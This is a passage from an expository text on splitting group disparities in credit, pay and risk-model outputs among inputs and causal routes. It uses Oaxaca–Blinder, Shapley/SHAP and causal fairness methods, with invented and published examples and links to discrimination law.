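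## Dividing the gap among the model's inputs

An American claimant has to show that a particular practice causes a disparity, so it matters how much of the gap each input accounts for. In a linear score, an input's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that input. That rule doesn't work for decisions that depend on several conditions at once, or for most machine-learning models. More general methods divide the total gap among the inputs. The oldest come from demography and labour economics.

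### Death rates and wages

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to compare death rates between populations of different ages. Suppose that 40% of the people in town P are over 65, compared with 20% in town Q. Each year 50 in every 1,000 older people die in P and 40 in Q, while 5 in every 1,000 younger people die in both. (All these figures are invented.) The overall death rates are 23 per 1,000 in P and 12 in Q. Kitagawa's formula splits the difference of 11 in two:

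difference = Σ (share in P − share in Q) × (average of the two death rates) + Σ (death rate in P − death rate in Q) × (average of the two shares)

Both sums run over the age groups. The first, the composition effect, is 0.2 × 45 for older people plus −0.2 × 5 for younger people, or 8 in total. The second is 10 × 0.3 = 3. Age therefore accounts for 8 of the 11 extra deaths, and the other 3 occur because older people die at a higher rate in P.

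In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied the same idea to wages. They fitted one linear formula to each group and compared the two:

gap = Σ (mean in A − mean in B) × effect in B + [ (constant in A − constant in B) + Σ mean in A × (effect in A − effect in B) ]

The sums run over characteristics such as education and experience. Economists call the first sum the explained part, because it comes from differences in those characteristics. The bracket is the unexplained part, which comes from employers paying the groups differently for the same characteristics, or from characteristics that nobody recorded. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out that the explained part closely matches Kitagawa's composition effect if the regression has a separate indicator for each of her categories.

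A gap can be fully explained in this sense without being justified. When a model applies one formula to everyone and doesn't use group membership, the gap has no unexplained part, because the effects and the constant are the same for both groups. The whole six-point gap in the invented credit score is therefore explained. Any gap that came from Duke Power's diploma requirement was also explained, but the requirement was unlawful.

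The method also requires choosing a reference group. Suppose the lender had two formulas, and a year at an address was worth 1 point to members of A but only half a point to members of B. Years at address would then add an average of 12 points to A's scores and 2 to B's, a difference of 10. If we value the eight-year difference in residence at B's half point per year, the explained part is 4 points and the unexplained part is 6. If we value it at A's full point, the explained part is 8 and the unexplained part is 2.

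Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested whether the choice of reference group can reverse a conclusion. They compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of an intensive-care dataset. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of the explained or unexplained part in 27 subsets, though only 2 of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. Reversals were more common with more flexible models. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, signs changed in 76 subsets, 19 of them significantly.

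In one subset, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 of those points. With men as the reference group, it explained −0.7 points, which was not significantly different from zero. A hospital that saw only the first result might look into why men arrive sicker, while one that saw only the second might look at how it treats men.

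A common compromise is to average the two answers, which gives 6 and 4 for the lender with two formulas. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (Koh, 2026) extends this average to any kind of model. Quintero and colleagues object that an average conceals the disagreement when the two answers have opposite signs, and they recommend reporting both. An expert witness should certainly report both answers. In the hospital example, readers could not tell from the average of 0.7 points that the sign was in doubt.

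### When two inputs work together

A single formula for everyone removes the choice between two sets of effects, but a similar choice returns when inputs interact. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if they have both a steady job and a long address record. In group A, 80% have a steady job and 50% a long address record. In group B the figures are 60% and 25%. If the two are independent within each group, the lender approves 80% × 50% = 40% of A and 60% × 25% = 15% of B, a gap of 25 points. (These figures are invented too.)

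To divide the gap, we can start with group B and change its rates to A's one at a time.

| Order of the changes (invented figures) | Approved after the first change | Contribution of job | Contribution of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job first | 80% × 25% = 20% | 5 | 20 |
| Address first | 60% × 50% = 30% | 10 | 15 |
| Average of the two orders | | 7.5 | 17.5 |

Neither order is more correct. Raising the job rate alone adds 5 points, and raising the address rate alone adds 15. The remaining 5 points appear only when both rates rise, because a better job record is worth more to people who also have a long address record. Shapley's rule averages over the orders, which splits those 5 points equally between the two inputs.

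An analyst could instead report 5 points for job, 15 for address and 5 for the two together. This is more informative than averaging and easy to do with two inputs. But twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, which is the main practical reason to average.

The example was simple because the two inputs were independent within each group. If they aren't, it is unclear who should get whose record when members of B are given the address records of A but keep their own jobs. Suppose that in each of two identical groups, half the members have both a steady job and a long address record, and the other half have neither. The lender approves 50% of each group. If an analyst randomly assigns the second group's address records to members of the first, only a quarter of the first group will have both, and its approval rate will fall to 25%, even though the groups don't differ.

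Koh avoids this by pairing members of the two groups so that swapping their inputs changes the records as little as possible overall. If the groups are identical, each person is paired with someone who has the same record, so swapping changes nothing. The pairing is still a convention, and a different one could divide the same gap differently among the inputs. The choice of pairing does not affect the split between the total composition effect and the part due to different formulas.

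### Applying Shapley's rule to a model's gap

Counterfactual explanations are a more common approach to explaining unfairness than Shapley's rule. They describe a small change to someone's record that would reverse the decision, and Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) found in *On Explaining Unfairness* that most research used them. Researchers can average the size of that change over the refused members of a group and call it the group's burden. A difference in burden shows that refused members of one group need larger changes on average to be approved, but it doesn't divide the gap in approvals among the inputs.

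Scott Lundberg, who co-developed SHAP, proposed a method in 2020 that does. It averages each input's SHAP values over group A and over group B and subtracts, as we did for the credit score, and the results add up to the gap for any model:

gap = Σ (mean SHAP value in A − mean SHAP value in B)

Each term in the sum is one input's contribution to the gap. In the job-and-address example, the contributions are again 7.5 and 17.5 if the analyst calculates the SHAP values using the applicants from both groups as the reference population.

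Begley and colleagues reached a similar method by a different route. They changed the quantity that Shapley's rule divides. If f(x) is the model's output for a person and p is the share of the population in that person's group, they define

g = f(x) / p for a member of A, and g = −f(x) / p for a member of B

The gap is the average of g over everybody. In the invented credit score, each group is half the population, so g is twice the score for members of A and minus twice the score for members of B. It averages 136 in A and −124 in B, so its average over everybody is 6.

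The value of a set of inputs is then the average of g when those inputs have the person's own values and the rest come from people chosen at random. The person's true group always determines the sign. With no inputs known, both groups have the same average output and the value is zero. With all of them known, the value is the whole gap. This gives what Begley and colleagues call the sum rule:

Σ contributions = average output in A − average output in B

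Each person's weight in g is a constant, so it multiplies their ordinary SHAP values. Lundberg's method and Begley's therefore give identical contributions if they explain the same output with the same reference population. In practice, the outputs may differ. The tutorial in SHAP's documentation divides a gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), while Begley and colleagues divide a gap in predicted probabilities. An input's share can differ between these two gaps, and neither share necessarily equals its share of the gap in approvals.

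Begley and colleagues also adapt g to other definitions of a gap. To explain a difference in error rates, they apply the same steps to people with the same true outcome, such as everyone who repaid. They can also compare only people who share a characteristic that the analyst considers a legitimate basis for decisions. That version needs care in a legal dispute, because it removes the characteristic's effect from the gap before anyone has shown that the characteristic is legitimate.

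### The choice of reference population

SHAP adds a model's inputs one at a time and fills in those not yet added with values from a reference population. In a linear model, the reference population cancels out of the inputs' contributions to the gap, but in a model with interactions it may not.

Suppose the analyst of the job-and-address rule uses the lender's older customers as the reference population, and that 50% of them have a steady job and 80% a long address record. If job is added first, it matters only for the 80% of reference customers with a long address record, so the 20-point difference in jobs accounts for 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. If address is added first, it accounts for 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points, which leaves 12.5 for job. Averaging over the two orders gives job 14.25 points and address 10.75.

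The model, the applicants and the 25-point gap haven't changed, but job now contributes more than address. Someone who wanted to defend the address requirement could choose the older customers for that reason. The applicants themselves are a more natural choice for explaining why their own approval rates differ, and any mixture of groups A and B gives 7.5 and 17.5 points here. An expert who uses another population should have to justify that choice.

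### How certain the contributions are

A contribution calculated from a sample has sampling error. *Shapley meets Rawls* provides significance tests for such contributions. The method applies Shapley's rule twice, first to divide a measure of the model's performance between the groups, then to divide each group's part among the inputs. With only two groups, the first stage does little more than restate the gap, and its test is the standard one for comparing two proportions. The second stage is more useful because it gives each input's contribution a margin of error.

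The paper tests this on the same census data as Begley and colleagues, with a model that uses age, education, weekly work hours and marital status to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. The gap is in the true positive rate, the share of these high earners whom the model correctly identifies. This rate was about 24 percentage points higher for men than for women (95% confidence interval 20 to 28).

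Under Shapley's rule, age contributed about 21 points to the gap (18 to 25) and weekly hours 14 (11 to 17). Education contributed 3, which was not significantly different from zero. Marital status contributed −15 (−22 to −8), so it narrowed the gap, whereas in Begley and colleagues' model it contributed to the gap in men's favour. These results don't contradict each other, because the models have different inputs and the totals being divided are different. Begley and colleagues divided the gap in predictions for everybody, while *Shapley meets Rawls* divides the gap among high earners only. Whether marital status "causes the bias" in this data therefore depends on which bias is meant.

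These intervals assume Shapley's rule. *Shapley meets Rawls* also tries four other rules whose contributions add up to the total. For example, the equal surplus rule gives each input what it achieves alone and splits the rest equally, while the solidarity rule spreads the gains more evenly among inputs that join together. The table converts the results under three of the rules to percentages of the gap, so columns may not add up to exactly 100.

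| Input | Shapley | Equal surplus | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 89% | 170% | 54% |
| Education | 14% | −32% | 17% |
| Weekly hours | 58% | 45% | 36% |
| Marital status | −61% | −84% | −8% |

Because the rules can disagree, the paper counts an input as a source of unfairness if at least three of the five find a significant difference. Age, weekly hours and marital status all meet this test. The rules agree on the direction for age and hours, which is reasonable evidence that both widen the gap. The evidence for how much they widen it is much weaker. Age's contribution has a confidence interval of 18 to 25 points under Shapley's rule but is about 41 points under the equal surplus rule, so the choice of rule affects the estimate more than sampling error does.

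Looking at an input's contribution in each group before subtracting one from the other can also help. *Shapley meets Rawls* gives the example of income raising acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its role would narrow the gap but lower both groups' acceptance rates. If an input instead raises men's acceptance rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would narrow the gap and raise women's rate.

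### Equal averages and unequal distributions

Lundberg's method compares averages, but two groups can have equal averages and very different results. Mougan Navarro (2025) proves this with a simple example in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. The model has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and subtracts the second from the first. One group contains everyone whose inputs match, and the other contains everyone whose inputs differ. The average output is 0 in both groups, but every output is 0 in the first group and either 1 or −1 in the second.

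Each input is 1 for half the members of both groups, so neither contributes to the gap in average outputs, which is zero. But everyone in the matching group gets an output of 0, while those in the other group get 1 or −1. If a lender approved only people with an output above 0.5, it would approve nobody in the matching group and half of the other group. Even comparing the full distribution of SHAP values for each input separately would not reveal this difference, because those distributions are also the same in both groups.

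Mougan Navarro therefore trains a second model to predict a person's group from all of their SHAP values together. If it predicts better than chance, the first model is using some combination of its inputs differently for the two groups. This can detect differences that averages miss, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each input.

For linear models, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, measure differences in spread as well as in averages. Their measure of unfairness has four parts:

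unfairness = γ² Var(S) + Var(m) + 2γ Cov(S, m) + Var(s)

S is the protected attribute, coded as a number, and γ is the weight the model puts on it. For each group, m is the average score from all the other inputs and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Var and Cov are the variance and covariance across the groups. The first part measures the model's direct use of the protected attribute, and the second comes from differences in the groups' average inputs. The third arises when these two reinforce or offset each other, and the last comes from differences in spread. "Direct" refers only to the model's formula, not to how group membership affects people's lives.

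The invented credit score doesn't use group membership, so γ is zero. The group averages of 68 and 62 are each 3 points from their midpoint, so the second part is 3² = 9. The scores have the same spread in both groups, about 9.2, so the last part is zero.

Now suppose that payment records still average 5 in group B but vary more, with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 2. The spread of B's scores rises to about 12.8, and the last part of the measure rises from zero to about 3.3. The average gap is still six points, and payment record still contributes nothing to it. With a cut-off of 50 and bell-shaped distributions, the lender approves about 83% of B instead of 90.5%, while A's rate stays at 97.5%. The wider variation in B's payment records has roughly doubled the gap in approvals, from 7 percentage points to 15.

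Dividing this measure among the inputs is less satisfactory. Tierny and colleagues approximate each input's share with a formula that, for a model that ignores the protected attribute, is

effect² × Var(group averages) + effect⁴ × Var(group variances) / 4V

where V is the average variance of the scores within the groups. For payment record this gives about 3.2, close to the true 3.3. But the formula also gives 16 for years at address and 1 for accounts, when together they should come to 9. The difference of −8 arises because A is ahead on years and behind on accounts. Tierny and colleagues introduce cross-terms of this kind for correlated inputs, but the credit score needs one even though its inputs are independent within each group. Squaring also removes the signs, so accounts in good standing appear to add to the unfairness when they actually reduce the gap.

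Their tests on real data show how much the sources of a gap can vary. They measured the largest difference between the groups' cumulative score distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the protected attribute as an input. For a model of law students' grades, leaving out race reduced the difference from 0.43 to 0.13. For a model of violent crime in American communities, where the protected attribute was based on the percentage of black residents, leaving it out reduced the difference only from 0.61 to 0.55, because other inputs carried most of the same information.

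### Inputs that carry the same information

If two inputs are closely correlated, a model can rely on either, and the data may not determine which. Suppose the lender also knows how many years each applicant has spent on the electoral register at their address, and that this always equals their years at the address. Each applicant then gets the same score from all four formulas in the table.

| Weight on years at address (invented) | Weight on years on the register | Contribution of address | Contribution of register |
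|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | −2 | 24 | −16 |

The contributions correctly describe each formula, but which formula the lender gets may depend on chance during training. Worse, a lender could choose the third formula because it expected questions about addresses.

This happened with a real dataset when Begley and colleagues retrained an earnings model to ignore sex. The new model was as accurate as the old one and kept nearly all of the gap. The contribution of sex fell to zero, while those of marital status and relationship grew.

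Begley and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is hard to manipulate, since the contributions still had to add up to the gap. This is true of the total, which gives the method an advantage over ordinary importance rankings, where a developer can make the protected attribute look unimportant without anything else revealing the problem. But the experiment also shows that a developer can easily shift contributions from one input to another, so an auditor can rely on the total more than on the individual contributions.

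In another experiment, they corrected the model to bring the gap close to zero. The contributions of marital status and several other inputs then almost exactly balanced those of sex and relationship. The corrected model still used sex, which helped offset the other inputs. An auditor who looked only at the gap would miss this, although it could matter a great deal in a claim of disparate treatment.

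One way to handle correlated inputs is to return to Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which draws the missing values from people who resemble the applicant on the known inputs. This gives a stable answer, with address and register receiving equal credit in all four rows of the table. However, Janzing and colleagues object that this method can credit an input the model ignores.

Treating such inputs as one is usually safer. Address and register together contribute 8 points in every row. In 1977 the mathematician Guillermo Owen extended Shapley's rule to divide a total first among groups of contributors and then within each group. This works well for near-duplicates but is harder to apply to the census data, where somebody would have to decide whether marital status belongs with relationship, with sex or by itself.

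The method can also attribute a gap to an accurate input when the error is in the outcomes that the model learned from. In the SHAP tutorial's simulated lender, women's unrecorded defaults produce no gap by themselves, because none of the other inputs correlates with sex. When the tutorial adds "brand X" purchases as an input, a gap appears and the method attributes it to them, although the purchase records are accurate.

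The tutorial suggests temporarily adding sex to the model as a diagnostic. In the simulation, the whole contribution of brand X moves to sex, while the contribution of job history, which does contain errors, stays the same. This separates the two problems, but only because the simulation's designer knew that women and men were equally likely to default. In real data, the same shift would show that brand X had been standing in for sex, but not whether the recorded difference in defaults was an error.

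### What a contribution of eight points means

Years at address contributes 8 points to the 6-point gap in the invented credit score. If members of B had lived at their addresses as long on average as members of A, and nothing else in their records or the formula changed, B's average score would rise by 8 points and B would lead by 2.

The 8 points apply to B's average score, not to each member's. Someone in B who has lived at the same address for 20 years benefits from the rule, and someone in A who moved last year loses by it. Converting the 8 points into a share of refused loans would also require knowing the cut-off and the spread of scores.

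It also does not establish why the groups differ in years at address, or what would happen if a housing programme helped members of B stay longer in one place. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) sets out the additional conditions needed for a Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to predict the results of changing people's circumstances. Those conditions concern causes in the world, so calculations on the model alone cannot verify them. Whether the lender is justified in counting years at address is a separate question, and depends partly on how well they predict repayment.

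In a linear formula, deleting an input without changing anything else removes exactly its contribution to the gap. That isn't always true of other formulas, even if the model isn't retrained. In the job-and-address example, address contributes 17.5 points to the 25-point gap. But if the lender dropped the address requirement and kept the job requirement, it would approve 80% of A and 60% of B, and the gap would fall by only 5 points. If it dropped the job requirement instead, it would approve 50% of A and 25% of B, and the gap would stay the same, even though job contributes 7.5 points. A court that wants to know how much smaller the gap would be without the address requirement therefore needs the 5-point reduction rather than the 17.5-point contribution.

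## Tracing the causal routes from group membership to the gap

In the invented credit score, years at address contribute eight points to the six-point gap because members of group B have lived at their addresses for less time than members of group A. This could be because, for example, landlords turn away members of group B or end their tenancies sooner, or because more of group B live in regions where everybody moves often. The scores would be the same either way, but the remedies would differ, and a court might view the lender differently.

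Dividing the gap among inputs can't separate these reasons. More data on the same inputs may not help either, because Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) emphasise in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that different causes can produce identical statistics. One of their examples is the University of California, Berkeley, where the admission rate in the 1970s was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. Admissions committees might have favoured men, or women might have applied to departments that rejected a larger share of applicants. Favouring men would have been indefensible, but many people would accept a gap that came from the choice of department, so it mattered how many of the 14 points came from each.

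### Causal diagrams and the standard fairness model

An analyst can set out assumptions about causes in a diagram. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer, for example, means that smoking influences lung cancer directly, rather than through another variable in the diagram. Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption, and usually a stronger one, because it rules out any direct influence.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, proposed a general-purpose diagram that they called the standard fairness model. It has four kinds of variable:

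- The attribute (X) is group membership, such as race or sex.
- The outcome (Y) is the score, decision or result that differs between the groups.
- Mediators (W) are variables that group membership influences and that in turn influence the outcome, such as the choice of department at Berkeley.
- Confounders (Z) also influence the outcome and differ between the groups, but group membership does not cause the difference.

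Age is a typical confounder in studies of race. A country's white population may be older on average because of past migration, even though being white doesn't make anyone older.

The analyst has to assign each variable to a category, but does not have to specify how the mediators influence one another or how the confounders influence one another. This makes the model much easier to use than a complete causal diagram.

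The geneticist Sewall Wright had already split effects by route for linear models in the 1920s, and in 2001 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined direct and indirect effects for models of any form. But these methods divide only an attribute's causal effect, and a gap can have other sources. Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate this with an invented lawsuit. A company selects employees only for their high level of education. In this society education makes people less religious, so the company hires fewer believers. A rejected applicant sues, and an expert witness runs the usual tests for an effect of religion on hiring. All of them show zero effect, because the whole gap comes from education, a confounder that affects both religion and hiring.

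### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim therefore divide a gap into three effects. To define them for the credit score, write Y(A, B) for the score a person would have if the lender treated them as a member of A but their mediators were those they would have as a member of B. Similarly, Y(A, A) is their score if both matched group A, and Y(B, B) if both matched group B. The expression E[ … | B] means the average among people who are actually in B. Then

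direct effect = E[Y(A, B) | B] − E[Y(B, B) | B]

indirect effect = E[Y(A, B) | B] − E[Y(A, A) | B]

spurious effect = E[Y(A, A) | B] − E[Y(A, A) | A]

The direct effect is what members of B would gain if the lender treated them as members of A and nothing else about them changed. The indirect effect is the difference between their scores with the mediators they have now and their scores with the mediators they would have had in A. The spurious effect is the difference in scores that would remain between people who are actually from B and people who are actually from A if everybody belonged to A. This difference can't come from group membership, so it must come from confounders. *Fair Enough?* (2023) likewise places spurious effects before the attribute in the causal order, and direct and indirect effects after it.

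Zhang and Bareinboim's causal explanation formula connects the three effects to the gap:

gap = direct − indirect − spurious

We can check it by substituting the definitions. The averages E[Y(A, B) | B] and E[Y(A, A) | B] each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel and leave the average score in A minus the average score in B.

The formula has minus signs because its effects are measured in different directions. The direct effect measures a change from B to A, while the indirect effect measures the reverse change, as Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) explain in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*. The spurious effect likewise subtracts the result for members of A from the result for members of B. If members of B score lower because of their mediators, the indirect effect is negative, and subtracting it adds to the gap. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes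 another version of the formula, which starts from members of A and puts the minus sign on the direct effect. It is easier to reverse the signs where necessary and report signed contributions that add up to the gap.

The two versions can give different answers when the lender treats the groups differently. For example, the lender with two formulas gives members of A one point for each year at an address and members of B half a point, so years at address account for a difference of 10 points. If group membership caused the whole eight-year difference in residence, Zhang and Bareinboim's formula gives a direct contribution of 2 points (B's 4 years times the missing half point) and an indirect contribution of 8. The version that starts from A gives 6 and 4. The Oaxaca–Blinder method gives the same pairs of numbers for its two reference groups, and an expert should again report both.

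### The credit score's six points

The credit score uses one formula for everyone, so both versions agree. Suppose the invented country has two regions, East and West, and people in the West move more often. Group membership doesn't influence where people live, but most members of A happen to live in the East and most members of B in the West. Landlords in both regions discriminate against members of B, which shortens their stays by an average of five years.

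| Region (invented) | Share of A | Share of B | Years at address, A | Years at address, B | Average score, A | Average score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 90% | 15% | 12.4 | 7.4 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| West | 10% | 85% | 8.4 | 3.4 | 64.4 | 61.4 |
| Whole country | 100% | 100% | 12 | 4 | 68 | 62 |

The direct effect is zero because group membership is not an input. This means that E[Y(A, B) | B] is just B's actual average, 62. To find E[Y(A, A) | B], we keep the members of B in their own regions but give them the average scores of A's members there:

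0.15 × 68.4 + 0.85 × 64.4 = 65

The indirect effect is therefore 62 − 65 = −3, and the spurious effect is 65 − 68 = −3. The formula gives 0 − (−3) − (−3) = 6, which is the gap. The table breaks down these six points by input and by route, as signed contributions.

| Input (invented figures) | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Years at address | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
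| Accounts in good standing | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Of the eight points from years at address, five arise through housing discrimination and three come from region. The table is also based on the assumption that group membership explains why members of B hold more accounts. Those accounts contribute two points in B's favour, which reduces the indirect contribution from five points to three.

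The calculation shows only that members of A stay five years longer than members of B in the same region. To attribute that difference to landlords, an expert would need evidence of how landlords treat tenants.

### Dividing the gap among paths

A more detailed diagram lets the analyst give each path its own share of the gap. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called FACTS. It lists every path that can carry an association from group membership to the model's output, including spurious paths, and applies Shapley's rule to the paths instead of the inputs. To find the value of a set of paths, FACTS sends the person's actual group along those paths and a randomly drawn group along all the others. It then computes the values the inputs would take and runs the model on them. Finally, it compares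 the groups' averages for each path, as Lundberg's method does for each input.

In the credit score, the three paths contribute 5, 3 and −2 points. The first two both run through years at address and add up to that input's 8 points, while the third runs through accounts and accounts for its −2. Dividing the gap by inputs therefore summarizes the division by paths, but leaves out where the differences in the inputs came from.

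Pan and colleagues tested FACTS on a model that predicts whether people in an American nutrition survey will survive another 15 years. The model predicted survival more often for white people. Applying Shapley's rule to the inputs attributed 1.0 percentage points of this gap to the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. Using FACTS, they attributed about 0.3 points to the route from race through poverty to the sedimentation rate, and 0.6 points to routes from race to the sedimentation rate that bypass poverty. They attributed another 3.2 points to poverty's direct influence on the prediction. If the causal diagram is right, reducing poverty would therefore narrow the gap by more than poverty's contribution as an input suggests.

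Sometimes neither the data nor background knowledge shows which of two variables influences the other. FACTS can then merge them, as it did with the survey's poverty index and eligibility for food programmes. FACTS also has to estimate how each input responds to others, so its contributions don't add up exactly to the gap. On census data about incomes, their sum differed from the gap by 7% or 10%, depending on the type of model. With an older method of estimating path effects, the difference was 23% or 29%.

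### Ratings of defendants in Florida

American courts use the COMPAS program to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, applied the causal explanation formula to its ratings in Broward County, Florida. They treated age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. The table shows how much more often white people avoided a high-risk rating than non-white people, and how much more often they avoided reoffending within two years. The figures are signed contributions in percentage points.

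| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high-risk rating | 6.0 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 17.5 |
| No reoffending | −0.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

The gap in ratings is more than twice the gap in reoffending, and most of the excess comes directly from group membership. The direct contribution to the ratings has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

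But the COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race. It asks about much more than the three mediators in the diagram, and this analysis counts any influence of race through those other answers as direct, because an effect is direct only relative to the mediators the analyst has listed. We know the direct part is zero for the credit score because we can read its formula, but outsiders can't read the COMPAS formula.

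*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) divided the spurious effect, which comes from confounders, between age and sex. It compared the actual white defendants with a hypothetical population in which everybody was white but had the ages and sexes of all defendants. The risk was 2.6 points lower among the actual white defendants. Age accounted for 2.2 of those points, or about 85%, and sex for the other 0.4. The 85% is age's share of the spurious effect, not of the whole racial gap, to which the indirect effect contributes more.

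### Two analyses of the same incomes

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) present a tool that automates such calculations in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*. The user names the attribute, outcome, mediators and confounders, the software computes the effects, and a language model writes a report. They tried it on a revised version of Adult, an American census dataset in which men are more likely than women to earn over $50,000. This gap is in recorded incomes rather than a model's predictions, but the formula applies to both.

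| Confounders | Mediators | Gap in points | Direct contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Weekly hours | about 19 | about 16 |
| Family relationship, native country | Weekly hours, occupation | 17.4 | −0.5 |

In the analysis with education as the confounder, most of the gap is a direct effect of sex. In the other analysis, the direct effect almost disappears and 97% of the gap is spurious, nearly all of it because of family relationship. Berarducci and colleagues speculate that the gap is mainly an artefact of this confounder.

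That conclusion is hard to accept. A confounder is supposed to be a variable that the attribute doesn't influence, but a person's sex partly determines their family relationship, since the categories include "husband" and "wife". The data also include practically no female husbands, so they can't show what female husbands would earn. The tool's statistical smoothing treats high and low incomes as equally likely wherever it has no cases, so the small direct effect may partly reflect that default. The other analysis is also doubtful, because it assumes that sex had no influence on anyone's education.

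The standard fairness model also compares only two groups. Berarducci and colleagues estimated the total causal effect of race for six pairs of categories. The effects ranged from −12.6 to 9.5 points but averaged 0.6, so an expert who reported only the average would hide large differences in both directions.

### Causes that operate only in some subgroups

A factor can widen a gap in one part of the population but have no clear effect overall. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Youngmann and colleagues, 2025) describes ExDis, a tool that searches for such cases. Given two groups and a causal diagram, it looks for subgroups of the population in which some factor affects the two groups differently.

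In a survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, data and business analysts earned about $106,500 on average and back-end developers about $96,600. Among white respondents aged 25 to 34, about a third of the sample, ExDis estimated that six to eight years of professional coding experience raised pay by $44,000 for analysts but only $10,600 for developers. It found five such combinations of subgroup and factor. None of these factors had a statistically significant effect in the whole population.

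In American census data, having no personal earnings made people less likely to have health insurance in the population as a whole, but more likely to have it in all five subgroups that ExDis selected. Among manual workers in those subgroups, having no earnings still made people less likely to be insured.

Both examples compare occupations rather than protected groups, and ExDis explains gaps in data, not in a model's output. It also doesn't divide the gap into parts that add up to the total. Searching many subgroups and factors will turn up some differences by chance, so an expert should confirm any finding on new data. But an expert who tests a factor only in the whole population could wrongly rule it out as a cause for a particular subgroup.

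### Which routes the law might permit

Zhang and Bareinboim link direct effects to disparate treatment, and both indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact. This is a reasonable starting point, but causal and legal categories don't match exactly. In *James v Eastleigh*, sex determined pension age, and pension age determined the price of a swim. If pension age is treated as a mediator, the whole effect of sex on price is indirect, yet the House of Lords held that the pricing was direct discrimination.

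A spurious route would not necessarily give the lender a defence either. *Essop* doesn't require a British claimant to explain why the group is disadvantaged, so the lender could not defeat the claim merely by proving that three of the six points came from region.

Splitting the gap by route is more useful when the lender tries to justify the gap. In their work on parity, Plečko and Bareinboim propose a test that requires the analyst to say which routes business necessity covers. If a route isn't covered, it must have no effect on the model's predictions. If it is covered, its effect on the predictions must equal its effect on the real outcome, so a model may reflect a legitimate difference but not exaggerate it.

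Plečko and Bareinboim apply the test to COMPAS in a hypothetical case where the court permits differences due to age and sex but no others. The ratings fail on the direct and indirect effects but pass on the spurious effect, because the 3.8 points it contributes to the gap in ratings are not significantly different from the 3.2 points it contributes to the gap in reoffending. If the court also permitted differences in criminal record, the ratings might still fail, since that route contributes 7.7 points to the gap in ratings and 5.1 to the gap in reoffending. They acknowledge that their choice of permitted routes was arbitrary.

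In the credit score, the choice of permitted routes can even reverse the conclusion.

| Routes that count as justified (invented figures) | Gap still to justify |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Region | 3 |
| Accounts in good standing | 8 |
| Region and accounts | 5 |
| Years at address, for whatever reason they differ | −2 |

Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, argue that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that cannot be settled with data. They describe *Griggs* as a case in which race affected hiring only indirectly, through the unjustified diploma requirement. They also consider insurers who refuse customers from certain areas. Even if using postcodes were justified, the outcome could be unfair if discrimination had kept people of some races out of the better areas. Similarly, even if years at address predicted repayment well,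 landlords' discrimination would still account for five points of the gap.

Analysts can also be influenced to permit a route because doing so makes the calculation easier. In Okanović and colleagues' method, a user who permits a variable, such as education, permits every causal path from group membership that passes through it. To ensure the result is calculated correctly, the user may also have to permit any causes of that variable that group membership influences. Suppose the diagram included landlords' refusals as a separate variable between group membership and years at address. An analyst who permitted years at address would then have to permit the refusals too, or make stronger assumptions. A court should not accept landlords' discrimination as justified just because permitting it makes the calculation easier.

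### When the diagram is wrong or incomplete

Data can rule out some causal diagrams, but Zhang and Bareinboim point out that the standard fairness model fits any data, because it doesn't imply that any of its variables are independent of one another. Suppose that threats once kept members of B out of the East. The lender's data would be the same, but region would be a mediator rather than a confounder. Its three points would move from the spurious contribution to the indirect one, reducing the spurious contribution to zero and raising the indirect contribution to six points.

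One reply is that a diagram at least makes the disagreement specific. The two sides can bring historical evidence about whether group membership influenced where people live, and can repeat the calculation with each plausible diagram. Blau and colleagues tried different diagrams with ExDis. A simple default diagram gave results close to those from their preferred one. Diagrams that algorithms inferred from the data gave more variable scores, though the explanations were mostly similar. The two analyses of Adult show that other results can be much less stable.

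An unmeasured confounder can also change the answer. Suppose that older people move less often and that within each region members of A are on average ten years older than members of B, but nobody has recorded age. If each year of age adds 0.2 years at an address, then

error = effect of the missing confounder × difference between the groups = 0.2 × 10 = 2 points

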